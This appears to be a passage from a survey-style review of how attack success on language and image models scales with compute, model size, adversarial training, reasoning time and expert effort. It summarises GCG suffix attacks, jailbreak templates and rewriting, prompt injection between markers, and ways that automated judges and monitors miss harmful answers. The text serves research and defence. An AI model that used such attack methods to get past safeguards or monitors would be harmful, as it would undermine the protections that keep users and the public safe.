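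**The share of pretraining computation** is the attack's FLOPs divided by the FLOPs that went into training the language model in the first place. Howe and colleagues use it to compare attacks on models of different sizes. The table works it out for ten iterations of GCG on an invented text of 300 tokens. (An attacker can save some of this computation by storing results for the unchanged part of the text.)

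| | 7.6 million parameters | 11.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ten attack iterations | 5.9 × 10¹² FLOPs | 9.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs |
| Pretraining on 300 billion tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs | 2.1 × 10²² FLOPs |
| Attack as a share of pretraining | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

The attack's compute is the same share of pretraining compute for both models because both quantities grow in proportion to the number of parameters. For Pythia models, this share is therefore proportional to the number of attack steps, whatever the model's size. Howe and colleagues relied on this when they corrected a software error that had undercounted the attack compute for the largest model.

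The share is less dependable for Qwen2.5 because Alibaba has not published how much text each size was trained on. Howe and colleagues estimated 18 trillion tokens for the smallest model and 10.5 trillion for the others. On those estimates, the same number of steps is a 1.7 times larger share of pretraining for a larger model than for the smallest, so part of any apparent increase with model size would come from the estimates. Because the attacker doesn't pay for pretraining, the share is useful for comparing models but doesn't give the price of an attack.

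### How success grows with computation

Whatever the model's size, attack success rose smoothly as the attacker spent more. The relation is close to

p / (1 − p) = k · Cᵃ

where p is the attack success rate, C the attacker's computation, and k and a are constants fitted to the data. The left side is the odds of success, so a rate of 10% means odds of one to nine. To get from 10% to 50%, an attacker has to multiply the odds by nine. If a is 1, that takes nine times as much computation. If a is 0.5, it takes 81 times as much. (Both values of a are invented.)

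In most combinations of model family, task and attack, larger models had a smaller *a*, so the attacker needed proportionally more compute for each further gain. But size made almost no difference to *a* for GCG on PasswordMatch and WordLength, and for BEAST on spam, larger models had a larger *a* in both families.

Under this formula, an attack's success rate rises smoothly with computation, so a rate of 2% after a short attack mostly reflects the tester's computing budget rather than the model's robustness. Howe and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how success changes with computation instead of reporting one rate.

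### What adversarial training adds

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers against GCG. In each round, they attacked 200 training texts using the model's current weights and added the results to a pool. They trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from this pool and the clean data, with at most 80% attacked. They strengthened the attack during training, from 8 iterations to 64.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. On spam detection, an attacker who used 0.0001% of the pretraining computation succeeded about 50% of the time against Pythia. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. For the largest Pythia model, 0.0001% of the pretraining computation is about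 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, which the processor in the earlier estimate for image attacks could do in less than a minute.

Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas the robust image classifiers on RobustBench lose several points. One likely reason is that a classifier can learn to ignore ten tokens at the end of a text without changing how it processes the rest. A pixel attack is spread over the whole image, so it leaves no separate part to ignore.

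Larger models needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total because each round used more. Models that started with an advantage kept it, but training did not widen it.

The benefit also depended on how closely the attack resembled the one used in training:

| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 iterations | GCG, 128 iterations | Robustness carries over at all sizes |
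| GCG | BEAST | Robustness carries over at all sizes |
| GCG suffix | GCG tokens 90% of the way through the text | Large models keep most of it, while small ones improve slowly or level off |
| GCG suffix | GCG tokens at the start of the text | No size resists reliably |
| RandomToken | GCG | Small models fall from above 95% success to below 75%, larger ones gain less |

Size helped in the third case, where the attacker moved the inserted tokens slightly, but not when the attacker moved them to the start of the text. Howe and colleagues ran the start-of-text test only once for each model because it took so much compute. A defender can add such attacks to the training only after thinking of them, so a low success rate after adversarial training is evidence about attacks similar to those used in training. A larger model widens that range only somewhat.

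### The balance between attacker and defender

More computation helps both attackers and defenders, so Howe and colleagues compared how much it helps each. For each Pythia size on the spam task, they plotted the computation used for adversarial training against the computation an attacker then needed for a 2% chance of success on one text. On logarithmic axes, a slope of 1 would mean that when the defender doubles their computation, the attacker must also double theirs to keep the same success rate.

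At every size tested, the slope was below 1, so the attacker could offset a doubling of the defender's computation by less than doubling their own. With a hypothetical slope of 0.6, the attacker would need 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as much computation each time the defender doubled theirs. After ten doublings, the defender would use 1,024 times their original amount and the attacker 64 times theirs. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, also concludes that attackers have a computational advantage, based on experiments in which adversarial examples often took only linear time to generate.

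This advantage is in how fast compute grows, and a slope below 1 doesn't show how much compute either side needs in total. The defender runs adversarial training once, and it protects the model against every later attempt. The attacker has to run the attack again for each text, and at a 2% success rate must attack 50 texts on average for one success.

For a given amount of defence computation, larger Pythia models take more computation to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough adversarially trained model will take more computation than defending it.

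Suppose a developer makes the model ten times larger and gives it the same number of adversarial training rounds. The defender's computation and the attacker's computation per step both rise tenfold, so neither side gains if the attacker needs as many steps as before. The balance shifts towards the defender, as this extrapolation requires, only if the attacker needs more steps against the larger model.

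The Pythia results support this condition over the tested range, because larger models gain more robustness from each round of adversarial training. The Qwen2.5 models, a newer family, differed less by size after adversarial training, so they support the extrapolation less strongly. The extrapolation also requires the trend to continue well beyond 12 billion parameters, and no theory predicts that it will.

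The calculation also leaves out what the developer pays to pretrain and run the larger model. Few developers would pay that for robustness alone, but many enlarge their models for other reasons and would get the extra robustness at no added cost.

The attacker may also avoid the higher compute requirement. The slopes were worse for the defender when the test attack differed from the one used in training. In a transfer attack from a small model to a large one, each search step would use only the compute needed to run the small model. A better search method would lower every curve.

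Howe and colleagues note that GCG is an inefficient way to produce training examples, and that defenders could do adversarial training with less compute by altering the model's internal signals directly. Companies also combine adversarial training with measures the study did not test, such as filters on inputs and outputs.

### How defence computation grows with size

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) used data released by Howe and colleagues to estimate how quickly the amount of adversarial training needed for defence grows with model size. The analysis covers eight Pythia sizes up to 2.6 billion parameters and estimates how much training each needs before a 128-iteration GCG attack succeeds on at most 10% of texts. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, though Canale registered the analysis plan before looking at the outcomes.

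On spam, the computation required for the defence grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78. By this estimate, a model ten times larger needs about four times as much computation for the defence. Its pretraining takes ten times as much, so the defence fell from about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

With the invented 300-token text, one attack of 128 iterations takes about 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ of a Pythia model's pretraining computation, whatever the model's size. Reaching the 10% target therefore takes as much computation as roughly 540 such attacks for the smallest model and 54 for the largest. Howe and colleagues predicted this shift towards the defender, but it occurs because the computation per attack step grows faster with model size than the computation needed for the defence.

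The exponents for the other tasks were also below 1: 0.35 for film reviews, 0.40 for PasswordMatch and 0.49 for WordLength. Under the registered rule, the interval for WordLength was too wide for a verdict.

Unequal training is a serious problem with the data. To keep total computation similar, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest only 5, so the training attacks became stronger much more slowly for small models. Canale thinks this probably inflated the attack cost for small models and made the exponent look too low. The four smallest sizes had the same number of rounds, and the estimate for them is 0.25, but the interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to settle the question.

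Even if the power law holds, it gives only a loose forecast. A model with 100 billion parameters is about 38 times larger than the largest in the data, and based on the interval for spam, its defence cost would be 5 to 17 times higher. There was also slight evidence that the cost grows faster at larger sizes, but it was not statistically significant.

The exponent also depends on the training method. After adversarial training with RandomToken, no model of any size reached the target of a 10% attack success rate against GCG. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%, so the data contain no finite cost to extrapolate for that training method.

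### Image models and unoptimised distortions

For image models, the benefit of size depends heavily on whether the attacker optimises the attack against the model. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues tested 36 models on images with altered colours, overlaid geometric patterns, inserted objects, common corruptions such as blur, or changes of artistic style, with no limit on the size of the change. An attacker needs no access to the model to make these distortions, because they don't depend on it.

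Across these models, the attack success rate was 13.4 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters. Larger models usually have more training data too. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two effects, a tenfold increase in size still accounted for a drop of 12.5 points, and a tenfold increase in data for only about half a point.

Attack success rates can still differ a lot between models of equal size. The fitted formula predicts a rate of about 30% for a model with 198 million parameters, but the rate for SwinV2-L, which is that size, was 16.8%. Its design and training lowered the rate as much as a tenfold increase in size would. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that data quality, architecture and training objectives matter more than scale.

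The most robust model in Zimmerli and colleagues' test was the largest version of DINOv2, a family of image models trained on unlabeled pictures. Only 10.3% of the distortions fooled it, and larger DINOv2 models did better than smaller ones. The researchers say that gradient-based attacks remain to be tested.

Recent results suggest that the trend does not hold under white-box attacks. *Dithering Defense* (2026) attacked three undefended DINOv2 models, with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters, on a task of finding photographs of the same building. With a pixel budget of 3/255, every attack brought every model's score below 1.6% out of a possible 100%. Size had helped this family under ordinary distortions but gave no visible benefit here, though scores this close to zero could hide a difference that a weaker attack would reveal.

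Other white-box attacks on large image models have done less damage. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) reports that PGD succeeded at most 62% of the time against detectors of artificial images built on DINOv2. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) attacked the image input of two models that answer questions about pictures. One of them, Llama 3.2 Vision, lost accuracy immediately, but the loss levelled off at about 10 percentage points as the budget grew. The plateau may reflect real robustness or an attack that got stuck.

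With a defence in place, larger models sometimes score higher under attack than smaller ones and sometimes lower. *Dithering Defense* reduces an image to a few brightness levels in a fine pattern before passing it to the model. Under one attack, this restored the score to 72% for the smallest DINOv2 model and 89% for the largest, but the attacker had ignored the defence. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), which used a different defence, the smallest model scored 76.2 at spotting defective products under PGD, compared with 68.0 and 69.8 for the two larger ones, on a scale where 50 is guessing.

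### Deeper networks for detecting intrusions

In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a draft released for comment, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) trained networks with one to five hidden layers to recognise malicious internet traffic. In about 2,200 experiments with white-box attacks, including the gradient-sign step and PGD, the attack success rate rose on average with each added layer.

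One suggested explanation is that deeper networks draw more convoluted boundaries between harmless and malicious traffic, which gives an attacker more ways to cross them, but the experiments do not test this directly. Attacks also generally succeeded more often as the networks used more of the 123 available features, in line with the earlier formula for linear classifiers. However, networks with 12 features, the smallest set, were sometimes easier to fool than those with 30.

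The paper's most surprising claim is that a network with one hidden layer, 30 features and no defence resisted attacks better than deep networks with adversarial training. At the largest budget, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time against the shallow network and more than 50% of the time against the deep ones. But the deep networks also used all 123 features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

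The shallow network's ReLU units are another reason for doubt, because their gradient is zero for any negative input. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking and count it as a defence. They used only gradient-based attacks, so they could not tell whether the adversarial examples were gone or only hidden from those attacks, as with defensive distillation.

The trend with depth is more credible than the claim about ReLU, because it also appeared with two other activation functions whose gradients do not drop to exactly zero. But it was observed only in small networks on one dataset. The attacks also altered features directly, whether or not real traffic could have those values, and elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge that an outsider would almost never have the access they assumed.

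## Chat models: counting the computation behind each successful attack

A chat model writes free text, so an attacker has no correct label to change. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud, and often add filters that check the user's messages and the model's answers. Researchers call an evasion attack a jailbreak if it gets a forbidden answer anyway.

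Deciding whether free text is harmful takes judgement, so somebody has to read it. Because there are thousands of answers to read, testers usually use another language model, called a judge, to assess them.

The input also has no natural limit. Image tests limit the change to each pixel because a large enough change turns a cat into a dog, and then "dog" is the right answer. A chat model should withhold a forbidden answer whatever the input, so the attacker may write anything, at any length. When a company runs the model on its own servers, it can update the model without telling anyone, so two people testing it a month apart may be attacking different systems.

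### The argument that the field has stopped making progress

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that these changes make adversarial problems harder to define, solve and evaluate than they were for classifiers. They warn that another decade of work may produce no meaningful progress. Two of the four authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, took part in many of the audits that broke earlier defences.

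If every input that leads to harmful text counts as an attack, worthless inputs count too, such as a request to repeat a harmful passage the attacker already has. Attackers are also allowed more powers than before. Someone who has a chat model's weights may retrain it, because they want only the forbidden information and don't care what else the model can still do. Allowing retraining would make the test pointless for an image classifier, since anyone can train a classifier to be wrong.

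Attacks on chat models are harder to search for because no loss function measures harm and tokens are discrete. Gradient searches use a substitute goal, such as making the answer likely to open with an agreement to help. Rando and colleagues describe these searches as extremely inefficient and close to random, and they report that people still find stronger attacks than programs do. For image classifiers, programs found the stronger attacks. The weakness of automated search on chat models hurts defenders, because adversarial training needs a program that can produce thousands of strong attacks.

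A tester has to measure a model's usefulness as well as its safety, because a model that refuses everything is perfectly safe but useless. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, the filter and the judge will tend to miss the same harmful answers, so the defence can get a nearly perfect score while letting those answers through.

*Position* also responds to researchers who think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than attacks on images, because a chat model never needs to explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier must still recognise cats. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Methods that look for signs of harm in the model's internal signals also resemble the detectors of adversarial images, which attackers learned to evade.

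Others hold that a company only has to make failures rare, by surrounding the model with filters and keeping the details secret. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but it also keeps outsiders from running adaptive attacks, so nobody can check how strong the protection is. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that typical attacks may fail more often while the worst case has barely improved.

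The remaining objection is that the problems only look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Rando and colleagues partly agree, and they want papers to state their purpose. They consider a demonstration against a real product worthwhile if the potential harm is clear, even when nobody can measure it exactly. They think scientific work should choose narrow problems with formal limits, like the earlier pixel budget. Howe and colleagues set such a limit when they allowed their attacker a ten-token suffix.

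Their strongest argument is about measurement, but it doesn't show that there is no progress, because a field may be making progress it cannot measure.

### Risk as a function of computation

*Risk Under Pressure*, by Malikeh Ehghaghi, Boglárka Ecsedi and colleagues, proposes a better measure of the attacker's effort. Testers usually report the share of attacks that succeed within a fixed number of queries. That success rate treats a model that fails on the first attempt and one that fails on the tenth as equally weak. It also counts a query that takes one forward pass the same as one that takes more than a hundred.

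Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore count FLOPs, in units of 10¹² (TFLOPs). They attacked open-weight chat models with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and allowed up to ten steps for each request. After every step, a judge with 8 billion parameters read the answer, and the attack stopped as soon as the judge called an answer unsafe. They compared three types of attack:

- **Templates** wrap the request in a ready-made text, chosen at random from a set of eight.
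- **Rewriting** uses a second language model, with 7 billion parameters, to reword the request after each failure.
- **Gradient search** adds 20 tokens to the request and replaces one of them at each step, after testing 128 candidates, much as in the attacks on text classifiers.

For a limit of λ steps, the risk R(λ) is the share of attacks that succeed within λ steps. C(λ) is the average computation used per request, counting each attack until it succeeds or reaches the limit. Plotting R against C for increasing λ gives the risk–compute curve. Ehghaghi and colleagues take two summary figures from it:

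C₅₀ = the smallest C(λ) for which R(λ) ≥ 0.5

AE = (1 / C_max) · ∫ R dC

C₅₀ is the computation an attack needs to reach 50% risk, and it is infinite if the attack doesn't reach 50% within ten steps. AE, the average efficiency, is the area under the curve divided by the computation at the curve's right-hand end.

Suppose each step takes 10 TFLOPs, and 40 of 100 requests succeed at the first step and 20 more at the second. The curve passes through 40% at 10 TFLOPs. Only 60 requests need a second step, so the curve reaches 60% at 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 16 TFLOPs, and C₅₀ is 16. This is the average over all requests, including failures, so the computation per success is 16 / 0.6, or about 27 TFLOPs. In general, the computation per success at this point is at most twice C₅₀.

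The formula for average efficiency (AE) doesn't match the published figures. It divides an area by its width, which gives an average height, so AE should be a risk between 0 and 1 (about 0.31 in the example, with the curve starting at zero). The results table instead gives it as risk per TFLOP. Where C₅₀ is finite, dividing 0.5 by C₅₀ reproduces the published values to within 20% for every model but one, so AE adds little there. It is more useful when an attack doesn't reach 50%. On one model where neither rewriting nor gradient search reached 50%, rewriting was still seven times as efficient.

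### How much of the twenty-fold rise is extra search

To isolate the effect of size, Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked three Qwen2.5 chat models that had the same kind of training. The table gives C₅₀ in TFLOPs, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 20.0 (99%) | 173.7 (81%) | 399.7 (73%) |
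| Rewriting | 15.5 (99%) | 33.9 (97%) | 38.9 (97%) |
| Templates | 8.2 (99%) | 13.4 (98%) | 22.8 (94%) |

The computation needed to reach 50% risk rises 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest under gradient search, but only 2.8-fold under templates. The increases were 19.8-fold and 2.7-fold on a second benchmark, JailbreakBench, though it shares some requests with the first. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects strongly against attacks that require a lot of computation but hardly at all against those that require little.

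Part of the 20-fold rise comes from running a larger model. By their count, the largest model is 15 times the size of the smallest, so each forward pass takes 15 times as much computation. If everything in a step grew in that proportion, computation per step would explain a factor of 15, and extra search would explain the remaining 20 / 15, or about 1.3. These figures are an upper limit for computation per step and a lower limit for extra search.

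The true split depends on the judge, which is the same model whatever the target. *Risk Under Pressure* gives a formula for the computation in one step, along with typical text lengths. At the middle of those ranges, it gives these figures in TFLOPs:

| Part of one step | 0.5 billion parameters | 15 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient and 128 candidates, 100 tokens each | 13.1 | 196.5 |
| The model's answer, 250 tokens | 0.25 | 3.75 |
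| The judge, 2,000 tokens | 32 | 32 |
| **Whole step, gradient search** | 45.4 | 232.3 |
| **Whole step, templates** | 32.3 | 35.8 |

With the judge included, a step of gradient search takes only about five times as much computation against the larger model as against the smaller one. The attack must then have needed about four times as many steps to reach the 20-fold total. The larger model would therefore be considerably harder to break, as well as taking more computation to run.

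### What the totals say about the judge

The published totals do not fit this formula. For the smallest model, templates reached 50% risk after 8.2 TFLOPs, but a single call to the judge should take 29 to 35 TFLOPs at the stated lengths. The program truncates long requests and answers before passing them to the judge, but even if only about 1,000 tokens remained, one call would take 16 TFLOPs, about twice the reported total.

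Ehghaghi and colleagues must also have counted the judge's computation. At the stated average lengths, the attack could have used at most ten answers of 320 tokens from the smallest model, which take 3.2 TFLOPs, well below their figure of 8.2. The larger model needs 15 times as much computation per answer, but the total rises only 2.8-fold. Without the judge, that would mean the attack succeeded against the larger model after a fifth as many attempts, whereas its success rate against that model suggests it needed more.

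Gradient search shows a similar gap between expected and reported compute. One step against a model with 8 billion parameters should take at least 168 TFLOPs for the search alone, but the reported total for one such model is 59.3 TFLOPs.

One possible explanation for the mismatch is that the totals count each operation at a quarter of its stated value. The formula would then give about 7 to 9 TFLOPs for one template step against the smallest model, where the paper reports 8.2, and 50 to 73 for one gradient step against the 8-billion-parameter model, where it reports 59.3. The factor of four might come from the judge, which ran with its weights compressed from the usual 16 bits to 4. But *Risk Under Pressure* describes no such adjustment, and compressing weights doesn't reduce the number of operations.

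If the guess is right, the attacks can still be compared with each other, because a constant factor cancels out. Under that assumption, gradient search took an average of 1.8 steps per request against the smallest model and 6.9 against the largest. Templates took about 1.0 and 2.5 steps, respectively.

This changes the meaning of the contrast between 20-fold and 2.8-fold. Under templates, the judge accounts for about 90% or more of the computation in a step and uses the same amount for every target, so the total can hardly grow when the target needs more computation to answer. A real attacker can read the answer without a judge. The attack's computation would then rise about 60-fold under gradient search and nearly 40-fold under templates. Each pass would take 15 times as much computation, and extra attempts would account for the rest of the increase. The claim that size does little against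 attacks that need little computation therefore depends on the success rates, which fell from 99% to 94% under templates and from 99% to 73% under gradient search.

These amounts of computation are too small to deter an attacker. At top speed, the data-centre processor in the earlier estimates for image attacks would take about a second to perform the 400 TFLOPs for the largest model, or four seconds if the true count is four times higher. Real programs run far more slowly. The gradient experiments took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for each set of 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defender should aim to make attacks require too much computation, rather than make them impossible. That aim is sensible, but the models in their study are far from achieving it.

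### Training that helps and then stops helping

Model size was not the main source of robustness in these experiments. Ehghaghi and colleagues also attacked four versions of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The base version was trained only to continue text. The developers then trained it on example answers, next on pairs of answers with the better one marked (preference training), and finally with rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

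| Version | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| After example answers | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| After preference training | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| After checkable rewards | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |

Again, the figures are C₅₀ in TFLOPs and success after ten steps. The second version is the most robust, and the two later stages reversed part of the gain. Templates succeeded 90% of the time against the last version, which people would normally use, compared with 50% against the second. The same pattern appeared on JailbreakBench. For gradient search, though, the last two versions are too close to rank, and their order by computation reversed on JailbreakBench.

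Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that preference training overfits to data with few attacks, and that rewards for correct answers don't reinforce refusals. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test them. It also used only harmful requests, so it cannot show whether the second version refused harmless requests more often.

Training aimed directly at safety did not make every attack harder. Reinforcement learning on harmful requests in ordinary language cut the success rate of rewriting against a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to 75%, from 98% for the standard version. The success rate of templates barely changed, from 86% to 83%, while that of gradient search rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues explain the result by pointing out that the suffixes gradient search finds look nothing like ordinary language. This fits what Howe and colleagues found for text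 classifiers, where adversarial training protected mainly against attacks similar to those used in training, but it doesn't explain why the model became more vulnerable to gradient search.

Protection also varied by subject. Template attacks on the safety-trained model needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% risk for harassment requests as for cybercrime requests. An average over all requests hides such gaps, but an attacker with a single aim needs only the computation for that subject.

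### The limits of ten steps

Ten steps is a very short gradient search. Each step replaces at most one of the suffix's 20 tokens, so at least half of the original placeholder tokens remain at the end. Howe and colleagues ran up to 128 iterations against their classifiers. An infinite C₅₀ in these tables therefore means only that ten steps were not enough.

Gradient search succeeded against the standard Qwen3 model 36% of the time, and raising that to 50% may not take much more computation. By the power law that Howe and colleagues fitted for classifiers, it would take 1.8 times as much with an exponent of 1 and 3.2 times as much with an exponent of 0.5, the two invented values used earlier.

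Attackers gain in a similar way by trying many times. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) reports that models that look robust after one attempt can fail rapidly when the attacker makes many. It also describes a method that predicts the success rate after 1,000 attempts from only 100. The predictions were off by 1.25 points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simple extrapolation.

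An attacker can also run the search on a smaller model. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi and colleagues crafted suffixes on one model and used them to attack the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. The suffixes worked on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests, and more search steps hardly helped. It is unclear how much computation this saved, because the paper gives the source model's size as 0.5 billion parameters in its results and 8 billion in its description of the method.

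All the targets were open-weight models with at most 8 billion parameters, and none had the extra filters that companies add to their products. None of the attacks was adaptive in the sense used for the re-tested defences, and Ehghaghi and colleagues expect adaptive attacks to make the models look weaker.

### What the judge gets wrong

Every success rate above depends on an automated judge, which can make mistakes. In one of the study's worked examples, the rewriting model softened a request about piracy nine times, until it became a request for advice on sharing open-source software. The target gave ordinary advice, and the judge recorded a successful attack. The judge's instructions included the latest wording of the request but not the original aim, so it could not detect that the two no longer matched.

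Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, measured how common such errors are. They ran five attacks on four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and collected human labels for 6,642 answers. The raters judged whether each answer complied with the harmful request, regardless of whether its instructions would work in practice. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance on average. One judge was right on 45% of one model's answers to unaltered requests and 58% of another's.

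Adjusting the threshold at which a judge calls an answer harmful didn't solve the problem. Taking a vote among several judges didn't either, because they tended to make the same mistakes. On some requests, almost all of them agreed on the wrong verdict.

To save labelling effort, Schwinn and colleagues sent the raters only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed the obvious refusals and left a set that was harder to judge than usual. Judges would be much more accurate across all answers, but a success rate counts only the flagged ones, so their accuracy on those is what matters. The audit did not cover the judge that Ehghaghi and colleagues used.

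False alarms matter more the longer an attack runs, because testers usually stop at the first positive verdict. Suppose that a judge wrongly flags 7% of harmless answers, independently each time. The chance of at least one false alarm in ten attempts is

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

The measured attack success rate against a model that never gave a harmful answer would still pass 50% within ten steps, so the model would have a finite C₅₀. After 100 attempts, the rate would be above 99.9%.

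Schwinn and colleagues found this effect in an attack that randomly alters the request and draws up to 10,000 answers to it. In one comparison, the attack had the highest reported success rate, but it fell to the lowest when they multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful. Human ratings of harm also stayed roughly level as the attacks progressed, so the extra computation did not reliably produce more harmful answers.

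They advise continuing after the first positive verdict and collecting several for each request, because one flagged answer is weak evidence and five are much stronger. They also released a set of 41 requests on which judges are more dependable, with an average accuracy of 70%. That is still too inaccurate to establish a difference of a few points between two models.

### Hours of expert work

People find the strongest jailbreaks, so their working time is often a better measure of the effort behind an attack than computation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the safeguards of leading models in partnership with their developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of forbidden requests.

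The experts tested two systems released six months apart on requests related to biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes to find a successful attack on the older system and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, for the newer one. Once found, the attacks succeeded at similar rates. The Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

The factor of 40 comes from comparing two different kinds of work. The experts found and applied an already public weakness in the older system, so the 10 minutes exclude whatever time its discoverer spent, but they had to invent an attack on the newer one. Each figure also comes from a single test by skilled people, and the Institute expects a novice to take far longer. Once an attack is published, a novice might need only minutes to use it, until the company blocks it.

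Even so, 7 hours of a specialist's time is a real obstacle, unlike a second of computation. It is also evidence against the strongest reading of *Position*, because something improved between the two systems. Rando and colleagues could answer that the worst case is unchanged, since attacks succeeded against both systems.

The improvement seems to come from better safeguards rather than greater general ability. The UK AI Security Institute credits additional safety training, separate models that monitor conversations, and quick fixes for reported jailbreaks. When it compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can be easier to attack, for example if it can interpret a language or encoding that the monitoring model cannot.

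The protection is also uneven. Basic, widely known jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and the same system was often much easier to break on subjects other than biology. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on these tests, puts the time needed to jailbreak one model for biological misuse at about 5 hours and also attributes the gains to targeted investment. With open-weight models, anyone can remove the trained refusals with few resources and switch off the monitoring.

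Such results are hard to keep current. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in a later test, in 2026, the Institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from verifying the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to a system that OpenAI had already changed when the result was published. It also doesn't show that safeguards had weakened since the seven-hour test, because the two tests covered different subjects.

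Money is a convenient unit for comparing an attack's cost with its value to the attacker. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for either would cost at least $14,000. That figure is a lower limit only for the attacks FAR.AI tried, and a better attack might cost much less.

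## Models that reason before answering: whether longer thinking raises attack cost

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Whoever runs the model can often set how long it thinks. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) proposed longer thinking as a defence. It reported that two of OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, were harder to mislead when they used more computation on each answer.

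Writing ten times as many tokens takes about as much computation as running a model ten times larger, but the weights stay the same and the operator can change how long the model thinks for each query. Unlike adversarial training, longer thinking requires no examples of attacks. It also tends to improve ordinary answers, whereas robust image classifiers lose accuracy on unaltered images.

Longer thinking may help a model resist attacks by giving it time to check suspicious text against its instructions. In one chain of thought from the study, the model first raised the possibility of answering 42 because a series of examples all gave that answer. It then identified the examples as part of a passage it had been instructed to ignore.

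### What OpenAI tested

Most of the experiments used mathematics problems. The prompt told the model to ignore everything between two markers, and the attacker could write anything there. The attacker wanted the model to answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. These goals make it clear whether an attack has worked. Zaremba and colleagues varied the thinking time and, in most tests, the attacker's resources.

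| Attack | Attacker's resource | Adapted to the target? | Effect of more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many examples of the wrong behaviour, mathematics | Length of the text | No | Success tends to zero |
| Rewriting by a second model, mathematics | Up to 25 attempts | Yes | Success falls |
| Instructions planted in a web page | Number of instructions | No | Zero success in most settings |
| Optimised vectors in place of tokens, mathematics | Number of vectors, search steps | Yes, white-box | Success falls, but enough vectors still work |
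| Rewriting by a second model, harmful requests | Up to 25 attempts | Yes | Little change |
| Altered photographs | Fixed | No | Success falls a little |

The attack with optimised vectors is the closest to PGD on images. A model normally represents each token with one of a fixed list of vectors, but this attacker can use any vector and so can search by gradient descent. When their size was not limited, the attack succeeded almost every time with only a few vectors.

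On harmful requests, the attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model thought. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grader, which counted an attack as successful when the attacker removed the harmful intent from the request and the model gave general information. That explanation is plausible because automated judges are unreliable, but the defence is still limited, because longer thinking helps a model apply a clear rule and few real policies are as clear as an order to ignore the text between two markers.

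Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between took almost the same number of attempts, 15.6 to 16.8. This is direct evidence that more thinking can make attacks take more human effort, though only about twice as much.

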